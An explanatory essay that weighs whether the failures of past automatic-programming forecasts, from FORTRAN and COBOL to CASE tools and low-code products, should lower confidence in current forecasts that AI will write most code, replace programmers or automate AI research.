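# Whether the failures of past automatic-programming forecasts should discount predictions about AI coding

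## What was forecast, then and now

Automatic programming means having a machine produce a program from a description of what the program should do. The phrase has changed its meaning as tools improved. A processor runs only machine code, which consists of instructions written as numbers. In the 1950s programmers began to use assemblers, which turn short names for those instructions into the numbers, and compilers, which translate programs from a more readable language. People at the time called both automatic programming. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, remarked that nobody would call them that any more, and the computer scientist David Parnas thought the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language.

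The tools came with forecasts that machines would soon program themselves, or that programmers would have little left to do. Reducing the need for programming has been the software industry's main project since the 1950s, according to an insider's essay, *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (2026). Now that AI systems write working code, people are making stronger versions of these forecasts, some of which extend to AI research itself. Sceptics reply that people have made such forecasts before. The strength of that reply depends on what people forecast in each period, which popular retellings often describe imprecisely.

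### The earlier promises

The best documented early forecast, and an unusually exact one, is the preliminary specification for FORTRAN that a research group at IBM wrote in November 1954. Scientists would write something close to algebra, and the machine would turn it into instructions. IBM (1954) estimated that, of each dollar spent on solving an average problem, a little under 25 cents went on "analysis and programming", meaning working out how to solve the problem, and a little over 25 cents went on paying people to code and debug. Machine time for debugging took about 25 cents, and so did running the finished program. Since FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", the cost of a problem would fall by more than half, with no change in the cost of analysis and programming. Three years later, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) described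 the aim in terms that would fit a product launch today. The computer would code problems for itself, as well as human coders did and without their errors.

COBOL, a language for business data that a committee designed in 1959 and 1960, reads like stilted English. Its designers expected novice programmers to write it and managers to read it. Gorelik (2026), a computer science teacher, quotes a line in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* showing that the committee agreed more people should be able to program, which is a much weaker claim than that programmers would no longer be needed. Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023), in *On the persistent rumors of the programmer’s imminent demise*, write that people hailed the languages of the late 1950s as ending the need for programmers, but they quote nobody from the period who said it. According to the consultant Roger Clarke, the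 languages made programmers much more productive than assembly language did and demanded less skill.

By the early 1980s, the stronger promise was easy to find. Fourth-generation languages let users state the result they wanted and leave the steps to the machine. One test problem, giving a 6% raise to every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better, took about a dozen pages of COBOL but a single statement in NOMAD, one of the new languages. *'Programming' by End Users* (EDP Analyzer, 1981) reported that companies were already letting staff outside the computing department write their own queries, reports and even some complete applications. It said that enthusiasts who saw this as the future could be right.

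*Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982) gave the wave its slogan. Gorelik and others date the book to 1981, but library catalogues record 1982. Its argument is more cautious than its title. In the preface, which Willison (2025) reproduces in part under the same title, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and were multiplying faster than programmers, so most future machines would have to work "at least in part without programmers". Others made stronger claims. A British company sold a menu-driven generator of BASIC programs called The Last One, because it was supposed to be the last program a human would need to write. In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* called programming a profession with no future, according to a clipping that Gorelik kept.

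Two efforts from the same period were more ambitious. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools stored an analyst's diagrams and data definitions and generated code from them. Butler Cox (1990), a consultancy that wrote reports for corporate computing departments, believed that integrated CASE and related tools would make development much easier in the long term. But it warned clients to treat the claims for these tools with caution, and to plan a move to them without fully committing to it. Researchers in knowledge-based synthesis went further and tried to write down what expert programmers know, so that a machine could derive a program from a precise statement of its function. In *The Future of Programming*, Wasserman and Gutz (1982) expected programmers of the early twenty-first century to work this way, specifying functions and outputs in a formal language or as sets of decision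 rules. They called this part of their forecast highly speculative.

Visual tools replaced text with pictures. With a screen painter, the user drew a data-entry form and a generator wrote the code behind it. Model-driven development applied a similar idea to whole systems. In 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, launched a scheme in which developers would draw one model of a system and tools would generate the code for each kind of machine. The most recent wave before AI is low-code products, which let office staff assemble applications from ready-made forms and rules. A programmer's blog post, *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009), mocks an early pitch of this type.

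| Wave | Date | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers and FORTRAN | 1950s | IBM expected FORTRAN to all but end coding and debugging | Many more scientists could use computers without hiring a programmer, by Rich and Waters' account |
| COBOL | 1959–60 | The design committee, as Gorelik quotes it, wanted more people to be able to program | More people programmed; managers did not take it up |
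| Fourth-generation languages | Early 1980s | Martin expected most computers to work partly without programmers | Database queries and report builders spread; demand for programmers rose, as Gorelik recounts |
| CASE and knowledge-based synthesis | 1980s | Wasserman and Gutz expected programmers to create programs by specifying functions and outputs | The aim shrank from replacing programmers to assisting them, according to Mohammadi and colleagues |
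| Visual tools | 1980s–90s | Spreadsheets would free users from programmers and programming, a claim Rich and Waters report | Users got results alone, then had to maintain large spreadsheets much like programs |
| Model-driven development | 2000s | The Object Management Group proposed generating code from one platform-neutral model | Code generation took hold in niches such as embedded control software |
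| Low-code | 2009 on | A vendor in *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* offered analysts applications ten times as fast, with no programmers | Staff build simple business applications with little code; programmers remain |

The evidence for the table's rows is uneven. IBM's forecast comes from IBM's own document, while the low-code pitch comes second-hand from a blogger who was mocking it. The forecasts also differ in what they promised. IBM, the COBOL committee, and Wasserman and Gutz all assumed there would still be programmers. The clearest promises to do without them came from people selling or popularising tools for office users. So the claim that "they have been predicting the end of programmers since the 1950s" is only loosely true, and scoring each wave takes more care than one line of a table allows.

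### Four claims about AI

Current forecasts concern language models, neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and code and produce both in response to instructions. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and responds to the results over many steps.

Rich and Waters illustrate the job these systems might take over by following a new accounting system from request to code. A manager asks for it in a few vague sentences. An accounting expert turns these into detailed requirements, in the vocabulary of accounting. A systems analyst decides on the program's structure and restates the requirements in the vocabulary of programming, and a programmer writes the code. Others test, document and later change it. A specification, in the broad sense, is any statement of what a program must do. The manager's sentences are an informal specification, because they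 are in ordinary language and may be incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent.

People who say that AI will "take over programming" may mean that it will write most code, complete whole software projects unaided, end companies' need for programmers, or automate AI research.

The claim that AI writes most code is about how much of the final text AI produces. It can be true even if a person plans every change and reads every line. Gorelik, who is otherwise a sceptic, uses a coding agent daily and grants that the machine now writes the code in a way that no fourth-generation language did.

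Completing whole projects unaided requires much more. The agent would have to start from something like the manager's few sentences, decide everything they leave open, and deliver working software. One way to track progress towards this is the time horizon, measured by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate.

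Whether companies still need programmers depends partly on economics. Rich and Waters pointed to the extreme elasticity of demand for software, meaning that people want far more of it as it gets cheaper. If a tool lets one programmer do the work of four, and customers respond by ordering five times as much software, employment rises by a quarter. A forecaster could therefore predict the tool correctly and still be wrong about its effect on jobs.

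The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which falls somewhere between unaided projects and the end of programming jobs. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestone in shorthand as "full automation of coding". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a narrower working definition, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with engineers and AI together, 40 with engineers alone and 45 with AI alone. It has reached the milestone because it would lose less output by dismissing its engineers than by giving up AI, but dismissing them would still reduce its output by more than half.

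The milestone is also hard to tie to a measurement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1, estimate its doubling time, and project it forward to the level they think an Automated Coder requires. If AI goes from making an engineer 1.5 times as fast as they would be without it to making them twice as fast, uplift minus 1 has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

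The same group uses a second milestone for AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That team is a far stronger comparison group than a company's existing staff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think this milestone will probably be reached in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Research also includes choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results, so a machine that writes all the code has not necessarily automated the research.

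### What a past failure counts against

Even if every forecast of the end of programmers since 1954 had failed, that would be weak evidence against the forecast that AI will write most code, because machines can write most code without programmers disappearing. IBM estimated that a hand-coded program usually had at least five times, and sometimes 20 times, as many characters as the same problem stated in FORTRAN, whose compiler produced the machine instructions. By the standards of 1954, machines have been writing nearly all code for decades, and the number of programmers has gone up over that time.

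More recent American employment figures show a similar split. In the series Gorelik cites, "computer programmers", who write code to somebody else's design, and "software developers", who also work out what to build, each numbered about 700,000 in 2000. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The number of programmers fell by roughly 40%, while the two groups together grew from about 1.4 million to 2.1 million. Some of this may be a change of job titles. Gorelik thinks the work itself moved from turning finished designs into code towards deciding what the design should be.

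The split also makes sense logically, because a forecast that depends on several conditions fails if any one of them fails. Companies would need no programmers only if machines wrote the code and did everything else programmers do, and if new demand stayed too low to require hiring them again. The failure of such a forecast doesn't by itself show which condition was unmet, so past failures count against a present forecast only to the extent that it faces the same obstacle. That is more plausible for forecasts that AI will complete projects unaided than for forecasts about the share of code it will write, since a project includes the deciding and checking that earlier tools left to people.

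Forecasters who argue from history usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Here the base rate depends heavily on which outcome is counted. None of the seven waves in the table ended the need for programmers, but in most of them a tool took over some of the work programmers had been doing by hand, and FORTRAN took over a great deal of it. Someone might also object to the reference class, because none of those tools could do much with a manager's vague request, whereas a language model can at least attempt it.

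The record of past forecasts is mostly about something slightly different from each of the four forecasts about AI. How much, if at all, should that record lower confidence in each one?

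## The argument that past failures call for doubt

Sceptics who think the record should greatly lower confidence make three different arguments, often in the same essay. The statistical argument is that forecasts of this kind have nearly always failed, so the present ones probably will too. The causal argument is that they failed only because someone must decide exactly what the program should do, which is still true. The argument from testimony is that vendors and researchers gain from promising automation, so their promises are weak evidence that it will arrive.

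The three versions of the argument can fail separately. If language models turned out to make those decisions well, the causal version would fail, but vendors would still have as much reason to exaggerate.

### Counting the failures

Gorelik states the statistical version most clearly. By his count, predictions of the end of programmers have made headlines about once a decade since 1959, and he advises anyone who hears the claim again to "ask for better odds than 'this time for sure.'" His list goes beyond programming tools. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which would include programming. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year, roughly $320 million project to build computers that reasoned in logic and conversed in something close to natural language, but ordinary hardware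 overtook them before the decade was out.

These additions strengthen the list only slightly. Simon's forecast covered all human work, so it could have failed even if machines had learned to program.

The 1987 article in *Maariv* is more useful because it gave reasons. Its expert, Ezra Ben-Kochav, said that new tools had cut development time in half and required less professional knowledge. He also cited American studies in which fewer students were choosing computer science, which he attributed to shrinking demand for people in the field. Gorelik sees student interest falling in his department today. The profession grew for decades after Ben-Kochav spoke, so faster tools and falling enrolment are weak evidence that it is about to end.

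Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM, helped create the diagram notation that model-driven development relied on. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026), he recalls that developers feared for their jobs when compilers arrived. The publisher Tim O'Reilly describes the same period in *The End of Programming as We Know It* (2025). Most programmers stopped writing assembly code, but more people took up programming, and simpler languages such as BASIC then opened it to children and people working in garages.

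Counting past failures can't show whether the next case resembles them. Gorelik admits that he may be completely wrong, since most people on his list were certain and wrong. Most sceptics therefore also explain why the earlier forecasts failed. Booch's reason is that "your tools are changing, but your problems are not."

### Parnas's essay of 1985

The most careful statement of the causal version is Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to build it. David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on the programme's computing panel. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software. The paper collects these essays,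 and in one of them he considers whether automatic programming could solve the problem.

Parnas starts with the oldest paper he knew of on automatic programming, which Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site. Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible. Programmers at the time punched their instructions as holes in paper tape. In Gorn's system, they would write short codes such as CLA and the computer would punch the right holes. This system was an assembler, and the term "automatic programming" later covered compilers too.

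In each case, a person wrote what they wanted in a new notation and the machine translated it, which is why Parnas calls automatic programming "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language". A reviewer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) agrees that in the 1950s the phrase described languages meant to let scientists and other users, rather than specialists, write programs. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statistical version of the argument, because if automatic programming only ever meant a better language, it succeeded every time, and only the expectation encouraged by its name failed.

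A specification describes either an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure, or only the result. If it describes an algorithm, then "writing the specification is really writing a program". If it describes only the result, the machine has to find a procedure, and Parnas thought the program it produced would usually be "woefully inefficient".

Sorting 20 names alphabetically illustrates the difference. A person could specify the procedure of taking each name in turn and inserting it in its place among the names already sorted, which needs at most 190 comparisons. Or the person could specify only the result, a list of the same names in alphabetical order. A machine with no built-in sorting method could find that list by trying one arrangement after another, but 20 names have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. At a billion a second, trying them all would take 77 years.

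Parnas confined his prediction about inefficiency to systems with limited computing power and strict deadlines, such as missile defence. He accepted that better languages had made programs more reliable by reducing the detail a programmer must handle, but he didn't expect another language to bring as large a gain as the first compilers had. He also doubted that describing a program's intended results would eliminate errors, because people made mistakes in those descriptions too.

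The last step of his argument would apply even to a perfectly efficient machine. The defence software would have to tell missiles from decoys, but nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle, so nobody could write a trustworthy specification. "In such a situation, automatic programming is no help at all", Parnas wrote, because the machine would turn a wrong description into a wrong program. In another of the essays he makes the same point about mathematical proofs of correctness. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

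The worry about inefficiency is now much weaker for ordinary software, because a language model asked to sort names writes a standard sorting procedure, learned from code that people had written, rather than one that searches through possible arrangements. The point that a detailed specification is already a program remains true, but it leaves room for large gains, as Parnas's own remarks about the first compilers show.

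The last step has held up best, because it concerns what people know rather than what machines can do. Missile defence is an extreme case, though, because no one can test the program realistically or fix it during the war. A company that orders an accounting system employs people who know its accounts, and it can correct the system after using it.

Parnas thought that specifying ordinary software was hard. In 1977 the US Navy asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs using the best academic methods. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still running in 1985. He learned that engineers can write complete and precise requirements, but often can't make the necessary decisions "until we can play with the system". Those decisions were easy only with experience of building something similar.

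### The causal version applied to language models

The programmer Gonzalez (2026) revived the first half of Parnas's dilemma in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a program that assigns work to coding agents, and invited readers to have an agent build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that the specification listed individual database fields, gave the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and included passages of near-code. When she asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after Claude fixed them, the program made no progress on a test task, which was only to create an empty code repository.

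By Gonzalez's own figure, the document is a sixth as long as OpenAI's version of the program. IBM claimed a similar reduction for FORTRAN over hand-written machine instructions, and programmers found it worthwhile. So even if the document is really code, it may be code in a much more concise language, which is what Parnas said automatic programming had always been. The failed build is weaker evidence, because it was a single attempt in March 2026 and coding agents have improved since. Gonzalez also points out that most programs that read YAML, a common data format, still don't fully follow its specification, even though it is very detailed and has its own test suite. Human programmers have evidently struggled with detailed specifications too.

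In *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, Schwab (2025), a consultant, uses an online shop to explain why the details matter. He describes the shop in one sentence: when an order arrives, check the stock, work out the shipping, take the payment and email a confirmation. He points out that this leaves open what happens if another order has temporarily reserved the item, how to handle a partial payment, how many times to try again if the email service is down, and how to prevent duplicate orders. Schwab says each answer raises more questions, and "someone must think through these scenarios", whether they write COBOL, draw a diagram or prompt an AI.

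Suppose a shop has one item left in stock. It can reserve the item when a customer puts it in the basket, but then abandoned baskets will block sales. Or it can wait until somebody pays, but then a second customer may lose the item at the checkout. A program could work either way, and the better choice depends on the shop. But a language model can pick one or ask the owner, so the existence of such choices doesn't prove that the shop needs a programmer. Schwab has to show that a machine can't make these choices acceptably.

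He supports this with history. COBOL made code readable, CASE tools reduced the typing and visual tools hid the syntax, yet software remained hard to build. If the difficulty were mechanical, he argues, "we would have solved it by now". This history is good evidence that deciding what a program should do is a large part of the work, but much weaker evidence that machines can't do the deciding, because these tools were not built to do that.

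Thomas (2025), in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, gives a different reason: customers don't know what they want. Dave Thomas, a programmer, signed the 2001 *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, which called for building software in small steps and checking each one with the people who will use it. He draws on the decades before the manifesto, when teams on large projects passed increasingly detailed specifications from one to the next and small early errors grew at every stage. In 1995 the Standish Group, a research firm, reported that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Thomas thinks some teams succeeded partly because they ignored obviously wrong instructions and talked to each other about what would work.

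Thomas fears that companies will lose this correction if they take the people out. But the remedy he and his colleagues proposed was to build something small, show it to the customer and adjust, and a machine that produces a working version in minutes shortens each round. His history is mainly a warning against giving a machine a description and accepting the result without understanding it. He more or less says himself that the old failures have nothing to do with AI that people use properly.

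Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) go further in *The Specification Paradox*. They use Fred Brooks's distinction between difficulty in the problem and difficulty that comes from the tools to argue that the better AI becomes at generating software, the more it depends on good specifications written by people. One reason they give is that a single misreading can spread from the code to the tests. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over $50 and the specification doesn't say whether that means before or after discounts. If the same AI writes the code and the tests, it may make the wrong assumption in both, and every test will pass. Thomas strongly opposes letting AI write the tests.

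The danger is real, but there is little evidence that the dependence is growing. Sirqueira and Faciroli cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which language models saw either single sentences or whole paragraphs. Seeing paragraphs instead of sentences raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 41% to 81%, and the older GPT-3.5's from 30% to 63%. The added context roughly doubled both models' accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence that the stronger model needed it more. It also doesn't show that a person has to supply the context, since a coding agent can search a company's documents or ask questions.

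Gorelik makes the causal version of the argument as well as the statistical one. Every wave of tools, in his account, took over a "chore", such as writing syntax, and left people the "mission" of deciding exactly what a program should do and answering for the decision. He says no wave has ever made deciding this easier. Yet he also says that the most valuable thing AI does for him each week is to stop and make him state his assumptions before it builds anything, which sounds like help with the mission.

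### Who gains from the promise

The testimonial version has a good example from the 1950s. Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department at the computer maker UNIVAC, described the coder's work as "the first human operation to be replaced by the computer itself". She meant a junior worker who turned a programmer's plan into machine instructions. According to *The Myth of the Coder*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, there were hardly any such workers. At a conference at MIT in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said their groups separated coders from programmers. In 1959 the US Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in data processing, and this kind of coder wasn't among them.

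The word "coder" came largely from people promoting automatic coding as a replacement for coders. Three 1955 pieces by Hopper and her team account for 60% of all uses of the word between 1954 and 1960 in the trade magazines that the article examines. Many people at the time doubted that automatic coding could compete with hand-written programs, and describing coding as the work of a separate, error-prone coder made the automatic method more attractive.

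Although Hopper exaggerated the job that compilers would replace, she was right that they would take over the translation into machine instructions. A self-interested promise can therefore be correct, but it is weak evidence because the seller would have a reason to make it whether or not it was true.

Parnas met the same problem inside the missile defence programme. He wrote that every member of the computing panel stood to profit if the work continued. Some people told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to go on because it might fund good research. He was also wary of demonstrations, because the rule-based AI programs he examined closely handled a few obvious cases impressively while their developers left the rest to future researchers. These are one critic's recollections and he names nobody, but they show how informed people could support a promise in public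 without believing it.

Among recent writers, Vredenburgh and Wong come closest to the testimonial version in *Will AI replace coders* (2026). Kate Vredenburgh is a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Lauren Wong manages business sales of virtual reality headsets at Meta. They complain that viral predictions of AI replacing whole categories of workers often come with "little to no evidence" and no economic model that a reader could dispute. They criticize, among others, a February 2026 post in which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called software engineers "the first domino".

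Vredenburgh and Wong's historical example is virtual reality, not automatic programming. Technology leaders promoted it as the next computing platform and a revolution in how people work, but companies have mostly used it for particular purposes such as training and design. The returns were unclear, the headsets were hard to integrate with existing systems, and employers did too little to win over their staff. This is a good reason not to infer from what a technology can do that jobs will change. The example applies less well to coding tools, which Vredenburgh and Wong call a success story.

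Vredenburgh has also interviewed coders and other workers, in a separate project with Marco Meyer. Some feared becoming "babysitters" who only check what an AI produces, and a database manager insisted that "the ultimate output is my responsibility". Gorelik similarly says that a person has to answer for the code's purpose. But the interviews are evidence of what workers value in their jobs, not of whether employers will keep paying people to take that responsibility.

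Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a more selective approach to forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was then writing closer to half of the code going into shared projects across the company. It concluded that people should put little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks but should believe precise claims in Anthropic's official publications, which have more safeguards against false statements. That seems better than ignoring everything a company says about itself.

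In the original forecast, Amodei also said that the programmer "still needs to specify" what the application is and how its overall design should work. Many people missed this qualification, on which he agreed with the sceptics.

The sceptics have interests of their own. Schwab's essay ends with an offer of consulting, and Gorelik teaches a subject that fewer students want to learn. Discounting testimony on both sides leaves a reader with less information, but it doesn't make automation less likely. Some forecasters have no coding product to sell. The Redwood Research author who criticised Amodei for hype still saw about even odds that the leading AI company would fully automate its research engineering by early 2032.

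### What the sceptics accept

Most of these writers object only to the idea that AI will replace programmers, so they give little reason to doubt the forecast that AI will write most code. Schwab calls AI's help "real and valuable", and Thomas loves coding with it. Booch expects agents to take over much of the work of testing and releasing software, and thinks the people who do it now will have to retrain. Vredenburgh and Wong expect a "massively disruptive" effect on coders' jobs. Gonzalez is the most skeptical, and denies that an agent can reliably supply details missing from a vague document.

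Even the claim that AI won't replace programmers is compatible with job losses. A reader who replied to Thomas suggested that AI would still eliminate jobs, because fewer engineers could now produce the same results. If someone must decide what a program should do, a company needs at least one person, but it may not need the ten it employs today. That person doesn't have to be a programmer, either. In Rich and Waters' accounting example, the accountant is the one who knows the rules. If a machine could ask her the right questions and build what she described, the company might employ no programmers, and the causal version would still be true because somebody would still be deciding what the program should do.

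## Which past forecasts failed, and which came true

A count of failed forecasts is reliable only if its quotations are. Besides Herbert Simon's forecast, which is one of the most quoted early AI forecasts, Gorelik includes one from 1967 by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. On its behalf, Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of the field, tracked down many published predictions and read them in context.

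### What the founders of AI wrote

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of the field's founders expected human-level machines within a few decades, but he found that people commonly exaggerate the best-known forecasts.

Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Gorelik dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon distinguished what machines could do from what they would do. He expected businesses to use machines where their advantage over people was greatest, and people to keep jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. If a machine did a clerk's work at a tenth of the cost and a digger driver's work at nine-tenths, a firm with only a few machines would use them for clerical work.

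This passage makes Muehlhauser unsure whether Simon meant human-level intelligence. That seems generous, since Simon explicitly claimed that machines would be capable of all human work, and in 1980 they were far from it. The context shows only that he wasn't predicting that people would have no jobs. Separately, he thought the occupation of programmer was far more likely to die out than to become dominant, because computers would increasingly program themselves. That forecast is more relevant to AI coding than the famous sentence, but it only compares the likelihood of two outcomes, and neither has happened.

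Minsky wrongly forecast in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and later said Darrach had made it up. Others also complained about the article at the time. Darrach described watching a robot hurry from office to office, but a researcher who had spent a lot of time with him said the team was changing computers and had demonstrated nothing.

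Minsky later said that he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of any such estimate is from 1977, when researchers in the field had already become less optimistic. Nobody can now establish what Minsky expected in 1970, so the *Life* quotation doesn't belong on a list of failed forecasts.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The most optimistic group was wrong by 1992. Few people would say that such systems existed by 2022 either, so the most pessimistic group, which was also the largest, did best. The survey came near the end of the hype, after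 several public disappointments, and may understate the optimism of 1960. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. Only three of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined date from 1971 to 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. In 1984, near the height of the boom, AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel where they urged colleagues not to oversell the field. The famous failures therefore come mostly from one generation of researchers, and their successors learned from them. Sellers of programming tools, however, made their boldest promises in the 1980s.

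### Collections of AI forecasts

The most cited statistical study of past AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

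Of the 95 forecasts, 34 predicted that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones, and that anyone predicting when AI will arrive should be far less certain. They also found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

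Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority or on some other kind of reasoning, and they agreed that this was an error. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was in the "expert" group.

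When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, 27% of forecasts by AI researchers placed AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 54% for people working specifically on human-level AI and 47% for futurists. Each group contains few forecasts, but mainstream researchers seem to have been less prone to placing AI about 20 years away than the original paper implied.

Even if forecasters in every decade predicted human-level AI within the same number of years, the latest forecasts could still be right. If it arrives in 2030, a forecast of "in 20 years" made in 1960 was 50 years too early, while the same forecast made in 2010 was exactly right. The two look identical on a chart of gaps between forecast and predicted arrival. Forecasters who give the same gap in every decade probably have little idea how far away human-level AI is. That supports Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be less certain, which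 allows for earlier arrival as well as later.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser worked with 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection, and about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that commissioned the search had close ties to the futurists, and most of the interviews appeared on a website it had created. Muehlhauser thinks a search from within another community, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts, and he declines to draw strong conclusions from the pattern. Armstrong's procedure distorts the sample further by recording a survey of many experts as one entry, dated by the median respondent, so the 67 scientists surveyed in 1972 would count no more than a single futurist.

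### How to score automatic programming

These collections cover human-level AI, so they don't show how forecasts about programming fared. The best documented of those forecasts appears to have come true. John Backus led the team that built FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957. That September, he reported on a survey of its users. Backus (1957) expected that within six months people would use it to program more than half of the scientific problems they were solving on the IBM 704. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, writes that a 1958 survey found the compiler generating over half of all code on IBM computers. That claim is broader than Backus's and may be a loose retelling of it, but it suggests that his forecast was about right.

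Backus had chosen a measure that favoured FORTRAN. A few of the programs that people still coded by hand were very large, such as calculations for nuclear reactors, and took up most of the available machine time. Suppose a laboratory had six FORTRAN programs that each ran for an hour a week and four hand-coded ones that each ran for ten. FORTRAN would account for 60% of the programs but only 13% of the running time.

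In 1954, IBM forecast that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. The forecast was half right, because compilers ended most writing of machine instructions by hand, but programmers still had to debug their programs. Three decades later, Parnas wrote that programmers spent at least as much time testing and correcting a program as they had spent writing it.

Few people now count compilers among the successes of automatic programming, because the phrase no longer covers them, although Rich and Waters judged that the field had achieved much of its original aim "long ago". Parnas noticed a similar habit in AI, where people stop counting a task as intelligent once they see how a machine does it. His example was arithmetic, which people in the Middle Ages thought required intelligence. If people drop every success from the category, only failures will remain in it, however much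 work machines have taken over. Anyone calculating a base rate for automatic-programming forecasts should therefore judge each one by what the phrase meant at the time.

The result still depends on what counts as success. One test is whether the tools took over the work they were built for. Four of the seven waves since the 1950s passed this test at least in part: assemblers and FORTRAN, fourth-generation languages, visual tools and low-code products. COBOL and model-driven development had mixed results, and CASE and knowledge-based synthesis largely failed.

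All seven forecasts failed if the test is whether programmers became unnecessary, but a forecast can fail this test because the tool succeeded. High-level languages made programming easier to learn, and according to Haldar, companies could train ordinary staff to program in COBOL within a few months. As software became cheaper, demand for programmers grew. A less useful tool would have left fewer programmers in work, and by this test that would wrongly count as a better result for the forecast.

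Testing the tools by the work they took over is arguably too lenient, since almost any product people buy automates something. Judging each forecast by its own wording is stricter and gives a mixed record. Backus's forecast for FORTRAN probably came true, and IBM's came half true. Martin's expectation that most computers would have to work at least partly without programmers also looks right, because most people who own a computer have never hired a programmer. The company that named its product The Last One was wrong, as was the expert in *Maariv* who saw no future in programming.

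### The sceptics' own forecasts

Sceptics also made forecasts, and the first people to doubt automatic programming were programmers. Backus (1976) recalled that many programmers in the 1950s came to see themselves as a priesthood with skills far too complex for ordinary people. Their main technical objection was that a machine could not write efficient code. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus agrees that efficiency took human inventiveness at the time because the computers were so awkward to work with. Some even lacked built-in arithmetic for numbers with decimal points.

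FORTRAN's compiler soon produced programs that ran nearly as fast as hand-written ones, though the sceptics' objection remained partly right. In a 1965 briefing for managers, cited by Haldar, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat a COBOL compiler, but asked how many such programmers an average installation had or needed. Customers compared the compiler with the work they could actually get, not with the best human work that the sceptics had used as their standard.

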